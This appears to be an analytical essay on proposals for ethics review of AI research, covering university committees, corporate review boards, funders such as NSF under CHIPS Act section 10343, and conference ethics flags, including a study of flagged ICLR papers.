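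Their example of good practice is the SAIL Databank in Wales, which holds about 30 billion records on health and other subjects. Researchers who want to use the records apply to a panel that includes members of the public and representatives of the Welsh government, public health bodies and the British Medical Association. The panel considers whether the research would add to knowledge and improve health, wellbeing or public services, and whether the results could identify anyone. It can approve a proposal, reject it or recommend changes.

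SAIL also has a practical advantage over most ethics committees because it controls the data. Researchers analyse the records inside SAIL's computer system and cannot take them out. Before they publish a result, a staff member checks that it does not identify anyone. Researchers can't skip this second review, although it covers only privacy. A committee has no comparable control over a team that downloads its data from the open internet.

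Adding reviewers can also complicate oversight. Some SAIL projects need approval from a separate national panel and an ordinary ethics committee as well as from SAIL's own panel, and the databank has found this hard to coordinate. Ferretti and colleagues, who themselves proposed adding specialised committees to the traditional kind, warn that oversight could become inefficient if committees overlap, or if their procedures are confusing and duplicate one another. The Ada Lovelace Institute repeats this warning. A university that sets up a data ethics committee should therefore decide which questions its existing ethics committee will no longer cover.

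### Training and shared records

Committees also need somewhere to look things up. The fourth recommendation is that each institution should create a hub for researchers, students and committee members, with five functions:

1. **Collect material on common problems.** This would include a list of datasets to avoid, such as videos recorded on Duke University's campus, which researchers kept using after Duke withdrew them.
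2. **Keep past applications and decisions.** Committees could consult them to stay consistent, and researchers could use them to prepare, with the permission of whoever led the project. The six mock applications are meant to help start such a collection.
3. **Gather the committee's policies and guidance**, along with relevant national and professional guidelines.
4. **List outside experts**, including civil society organisations and people with experience of the problem.
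5. **Point to the institution's other policies**, for example on storing data or paying the people who label it.

The collection of past decisions is probably the most useful of these, but it could also preserve mistakes. A committee that looked up the study inferring sexual orientation from photographs would find that it had passed ethics review. The collection would be a better guide if it also included what happened after each study, and the review two to three years after publication could provide that information.

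Petermann and co-authors leave open whether hubs should be local or national. They suggest starting with individual institutions and later connecting them to a resource run by a central body such as UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency. But a list of bad datasets is much the same everywhere, so having every university compile its own would be wasteful. The Turing Institute's free handbook, *The Turing Way*, already includes a guide to ethical research that any institution can use.

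### Time and money

Most committee members are volunteers. Workshop participants called the work "thankless" and said reviewers lacked the time to consider every ethical issue properly. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that its multi-stage proposals could take several times the hours that members and staff now give.

The added workload depends mainly on how many projects count as high-risk. Suppose a committee handles 200 projects a year, and two reviewers spend two hours each on every review. The table shows the effect of adding three reviews of the same length. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the time spent deciding which projects are high-risk.

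| Projects that get three extra reviews | Reviewer hours a year |
|---|---|
| None | 800 |
| The riskiest tenth | 1,040 |
| The riskiest third | about 1,600 |
| All | 3,200 |

Reviewing the riskiest tenth of projects again adds 240 hours, or 30%, which a committee might manage with a little more help, while reviewing all of them again adds 2,400 hours, roughly one and a half full-time jobs. Broad definitions of risk therefore add a lot of work. Under Gold and Purves's environmental test, for instance, a project goes to review if it uses a language model even once.

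The eighth recommendation is that the UK government set aside money for this work in its research strategy and future versions of its National AI Strategy. The money would pay for training, a wider role for committees, and continuous review. Universities and funders would also pay for members' time and outside experts. The recommendation gives no sum or estimate of what review costs now, so a minister who agreed with it would not know how much to ask the Treasury for. A university could start estimating the cost by recording the hours its reviewers already spend on reviews.

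## What companies, funders and conferences are asked to do

A university's ethics committee has no authority over research a company does with its own staff and money, and it rarely sees a project again once the researchers are ready to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute therefore makes requests of companies, funders and conferences too. It also wants everyone who reviews AI research to work from the same principles.

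### Companies

Members of corporate RECs said at the workshops that their reviews cover more than most universities' reviews do. Companies can afford full-time staff to train researchers and study the effects of AI. One company has a separate process for projects that don't involve human subjects or their data. Its reviewers consider the project's effects on society and whether it fits the company's public commitments. Some companies also name areas of research they will not enter. Many academics at the workshops said they avoid such bans, which could conflict with academic openness.

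Some corporate committees can halt a project, while others can only advise. None of the committees the authors spoke to had a lay member or an outside expert. Their members come from teams such as engineering, research, legal affairs and operations, so employees alone decide which risks to the public matter.

From 2020, Google's review of "sensitive topics" required researchers to show their work to legal, policy and public relations teams if it touched on subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race. In at least three reported cases, reviewers told researchers to "strike a more positive tone" and to remove references to Google products. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Google also fired an ethics researcher after refusing to let them publish a paper critical of large language models. Readers of papers from a company with such a policy have reason to wonder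 whether the public relations team changed the findings.

The fifth recommendation is that companies publish their review criteria and explain how they reach decisions. They should also report how many studies they have approved, amended and rejected, and why, with a few example cases, which could be hypothetical. Finally, they should consult outsiders more often and ideally give them seats on review boards.

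When the report came out in December 2022, its authors had found no AI lab that had published its ethics review policies and criteria, and none with an outsider on its board. They do cite a law review article about the ethics review process at Facebook, now Meta, which claims to consider what a study adds to public knowledge and what it may do for society. The article is less useful than rules that researchers can hold the company to, but it shows that a large company was willing to discuss its reviews in public.

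Companies object that competitors could learn about their research plans. For the same reason, many ask outside experts to sign non-disclosure agreements. These can last forever and carry severe financial penalties, so a small charity may reasonably refuse to sign one. Workshop participants suggested that companies could discuss their research practices with outsiders in general terms, without confidential details. The Partnership on AI, which brings companies together to discuss common problems, already offers a semi-private place to do so. Petermann and co-authors want companies that take part in such discussions to report what they did as a result.

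The objection is weak against most of the recommendation, because a competitor could learn almost nothing about a future product from a list of criteria or an annual count of rejected studies. Secrecy is a more serious problem with outside board members, who would see unreleased work, but companies have managed this for single projects. DeepMind, for example, said in 2022 that it had consulted more than 30 outside experts about its research on protein folding. The drawback of consulting project by project is that the company chooses whom to ask and when.

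The counts would be easy to publish but hard to interpret. A company that rejects very few studies might have lenient reviewers, or its researchers might drop their worst ideas before applying. Stanford's ESR, for instance, rejected nothing in its first year but sent many proposals back for a response. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the number of amended studies, and the reasons for the amendments, than from the number of rejections.

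The recommendation does not oblige companies to comply. DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and Facebook's research division had all shown interest in the project before the report came out, according to UKRI's *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, but that did not commit them to adopting the recommendation. Universities probably have more influence over companies than the report uses. The report calls published criteria crucial for joint projects, because a company worried about its reputation might censor a university's findings. A university could refuse to start such a project until it has seen the criteria.

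### Funders

The seventh recommendation is to reward researchers for thinking about ethics. A funder could do this by making a societal impact statement a condition of its grants, as Stanford does with the ESR. The Ada Lovelace Institute also mentions a proposal by Gardner and colleagues that applicants for AI grants and public contracts explain how their work will meet the European Union's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI.

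Congress had already told a much larger funder to do something similar. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports research across all fields of science and engineering in the United States. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on 9 August 2022, gave it 24 months to change its instructions to applicants. Under the section, which appears in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, proposals must include ethical and societal considerations where these apply. NSF's director must evaluate them, taking account of any relevant comments from peer reviewers. Applicants may cover:

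- any readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society, or a statement that no such risks are apparent
- technical or social ways to reduce the risks, with a plan for carrying them out where appropriate
- partnerships that could help to reduce harm and increase the benefits

Petermann and co-authors also ask NSF to encourage researchers to update their answers in their annual reports. This would be a form of multi-stage review that takes little extra work, since researchers have to write the reports anyway.

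The wording allows NSF to do little. Ethical considerations affect awards only "as deemed necessary by the Director", and an applicant can simply state that no risks are apparent. Such statements would probably often be unreliable, because Stanford's ESR panellists regularly found risks that the researchers had left out.

David Guston, who directed a centre on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University, still calls the change historic. In *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), he writes that Congress had never before asked NSF to consider such questions across everything it funds. Since 1997, NSF has judged proposals on their intellectual merit and their "broader impacts", but Guston cites the philosopher Adam Briggle's criticism that the second criterion treats all impacts as positive. Someone who wanted to improve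 facial recognition, for instance, could write about finding missing children and leave out surveillance.

NSF began asking for advice on 27 August 2024, more than two weeks after the 24-month deadline had passed, and took comments until 13 December. One of the seven questions in its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* was how to fit ethical considerations into merit review, in which experts assess the quality of proposals.

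Stanford HAI argued for assessing harms as part of NSF's merit review. Applicants already write a statement about the benefits of their work, so NSF could ask them to cover harms there too. Reviewers would then consider how the project might harm society, whether the researchers have a way to check for harm, and how well qualified they are to reduce it. NSF could add one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel, which might take less time than setting up a new process.

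FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, wanted a uniform process outside merit review. Seger (2024) explains in *FASEB Responds to RFI on Implementing CHIPS and Science Act* that NSF chooses reviewers for their knowledge of a scientific field, and they may lack the expertise to judge ethical or security risks.

FASEB's proposal is closer to what Stanford does with the ESR. But the ESR has handled only a few dozen proposals a year, while the University of California alone submitted 2,742 to NSF in the 2025 fiscal year (University of California, 2026). A separate panel could not give that many proposals the same attention. NSF could instead have merit reviewers look for signs of serious risk and send only proposals with such signs to specialists.

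By the summer of 2026, NSF had still not written the requirement into its rules. It had postponed a planned new edition of its guide for applicants because an executive order on federal grants required changes to the government-wide rules. In the meantime, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) made 16 revisions. Some carry out other sections of the CHIPS and Science Act, such as a ban on funding universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, but none carries out section 10343. Akashian's *Implementation of Policy Changes* (2026) describes a second set of revisions, made in January 2026, which dealt with public access, the sharing of results and data management plans.

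In June 2026 NSF published a draft revision of the guide that would rename it, reorganise it by topic and change some of the rules. NSF (2026) plans one more round of comments and hopes to issue the guide by the middle of the fiscal year that began in October. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists the main changes, including immediate public access to papers and senior leaders' review of funding recommendations. The list does not include an ethics statement, but it covers only some of the changes.

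Senior leaders' role matters for section 10343 because the law lets the director decide how much ethical considerations count. The University of California complains that the draft requires approval from an "NSF leadership official" without defining who that is or what criteria they would apply. If NSF added an ethics statement under these rules, applicants might not know whether it had affected the decision.

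In Britain, UKRI announced that the Arts and Humanities Research Council had incorporated the project's recommendations into its Responsible AI programme. This is a modest success, because the council had funded the report and the announcement came before the report was published. UKRI does not specify which recommendations the programme adopted, or whether its applicants have to write an impact statement.

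### Conferences

Conferences can reach researchers whom ethics committees and public funders miss, including those at companies, because AI researchers build their careers on conference papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring a statement of broader societal impact with every paper and had a group of reviewers assess the statements. Some researchers expected the requirement to become a formality. Others feared it would discourage certain kinds of research, or thought it made little sense for theoretical work.

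The following year NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with checklist questions, which it still used in 2026. A checklist takes less time but is easier to complete without thinking, so it doesn't address the concern of critics who expected the requirement to be a formality.

Reviewers at the main AI conferences can also attach an ethics flag to a paper that raises an ethical concern. Conferences seem to reject few papers outright for this reason. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one and accepted several others on condition that the authors dealt with an ethical problem. Reviewers who flag papers therefore have to rely mostly on persuading authors to change what they do.

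In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens using papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all submissions and their reviews, even for rejected papers. Of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026, 2,498 had a flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. The researchers searched a publication database for later versions, which often had new titles or different co-authors. They read the 601 most likely matches and kept 446. For each one, they found the reviewer's concern, compared the relevant parts of the two versions and recorded the changes.

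| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or experiments | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the authors did not change the methods and procedures at issue. In the other 17%, they took steps such as removing identifying information, adding safety tests or obtaining IRB approval.

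To find out why, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers could easily miss it. The team also invited 25 authors to interviews, and three agreed. One called peer review "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a coin flip.

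The study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they may therefore underestimate the influence of flags. The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Their authors presumably had the best reason to satisfy the reviewers, because they were close to publication.

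The 83% also includes cases in which no change to the research was necessary. A reviewer may flag a paper by mistake, or because the authors forgot to mention that they had obtained consent, an omission that one added sentence would fix. Of the 25 papers the team read closely, six involved practices that were already in place before the flag. The team also did not measure how often authors change their methods after ordinary technical criticism. If they rarely do, the problem lies with rejected papers in general and has little to do with ethics. Still, nearly half of the authors did not even change the wording, which suggests that a flag on a rejected paper has little effect.

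Nishi and colleagues propose three remedies, the main one being that authors who resubmit a paper should tell the new conference, in confidence, about any earlier flag and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then assess the concern without passing on the old reviews or scores to the other reviewers. This would protect authors against one mistaken reviewer, but it relies on authors to disclose flags honestly. A conference could check the flags on ICLR papers, which are public, but NeurIPS and another large conference, ICML, release rejected papers only if the authors agree.

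The second remedy is to require researchers to make an ethics submission before they collect their data if they want to submit the full paper later. By the time reviewers see a finished paper, researchers have already made most of the decisions the reviewers might object to. A member of a corporate REC also told the Ada Lovelace Institute that review at the point of publication can be too late. For university researchers, an early submission would largely repeat their own ethics committee's work. It would add more for companies and for projects that no committee reviews, though researchers would have to know well in advance where they wanted to publish.

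The third is to match reviewers more closely to a paper's subject, because authors tend to dismiss criticism from reviewers they think have misunderstood the work. All three would take more of reviewers' time, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that conference reviewers are unpaid volunteers who often lack clear standards for their reviews.

### Shared principles

The sixth recommendation is meant to provide such standards. The original Belmont Report followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers watched syphilis progress in Black men for 40 years and withheld the cure when it became available. The report's principles are that researchers should respect people's autonomy, including by obtaining informed consent; maximise benefits and minimise harms; and share the risks and benefits of research fairly.

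These principles are hard to apply when a researcher downloads a million social media posts. Even committee members working from the same guidelines disagree about whether such a project needs consent. "Belmont 2.0" would turn the general principles of AI ethics, such as transparency and fairness, into specific guidance for research. It would set a minimum worldwide standard for ethics review while allowing for local circumstances. Petermann and co-authors do not draft the new principles.

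The recommendations are inconsistent about who should create the principles. In the executive summary, national bodies such as UKRI would create them. In the detailed recommendation, an international body such as the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI would lead the work, and British policymakers would press for it to begin. The UK Research Integrity Office, a separate organisation from UKRI, would then write guidance for British universities, including common terms for partnerships with companies.

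The choice between UKRI and an international body affects how soon anything could happen. UKRI could start on its own and, as a funder, require the researchers it pays to follow the result. An international body would have a better claim to speak for countries that had little say in earlier codes, which mostly reflect Western ideas. But the authors want representatives from all nations to take part, and an agreement among that many governments could take years and end up vague.

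Brent Mittelstadt, whom Petermann and co-authors thank as a participant in the project, raises a deeper doubt. He argues that principles work in medicine because doctors belong to a profession with a shared aim, duties to patients and long-established norms, and can face legal or professional penalties. AI developers have no comparable profession, and many work for companies whose aims may conflict with the public's, so there is much less to make them follow a principle such as avoiding harm.

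Mittelstadt makes a strong argument against relying on developers to apply principles to themselves, but Belmont 2.0 would be mainly for ethics committees. A committee can withhold approval and a funder can withhold money, whether or not the researcher belongs to a profession. The argument applies more strongly to companies, where reviewers and researchers have the same employer.

Earlier attempts suggest that getting committees to adopt guidance is harder than writing it. The Emanuel, Wendler and Grady framework for medical research has eight principles, each with benchmark questions to help committees apply it. Some evidence suggests the framework worked well for committees in African institutions, but committees elsewhere have not widely adopted it. The Association of Internet Researchers has published three editions of its guidelines, which cover consent and privacy in research on online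 data. They are voluntary, and the Ada Lovelace Institute could not tell whether committees apply them consistently.

Section 10343 applies the same idea on a smaller scale, through a funder. It requires NSF to produce clear guidance on what counts as a readily foreseeable risk and, as far as practicable, to make that guidance consistent with the existing rules on human subjects. American applicants would have a strong reason to read the guidance because their grants could depend on it.
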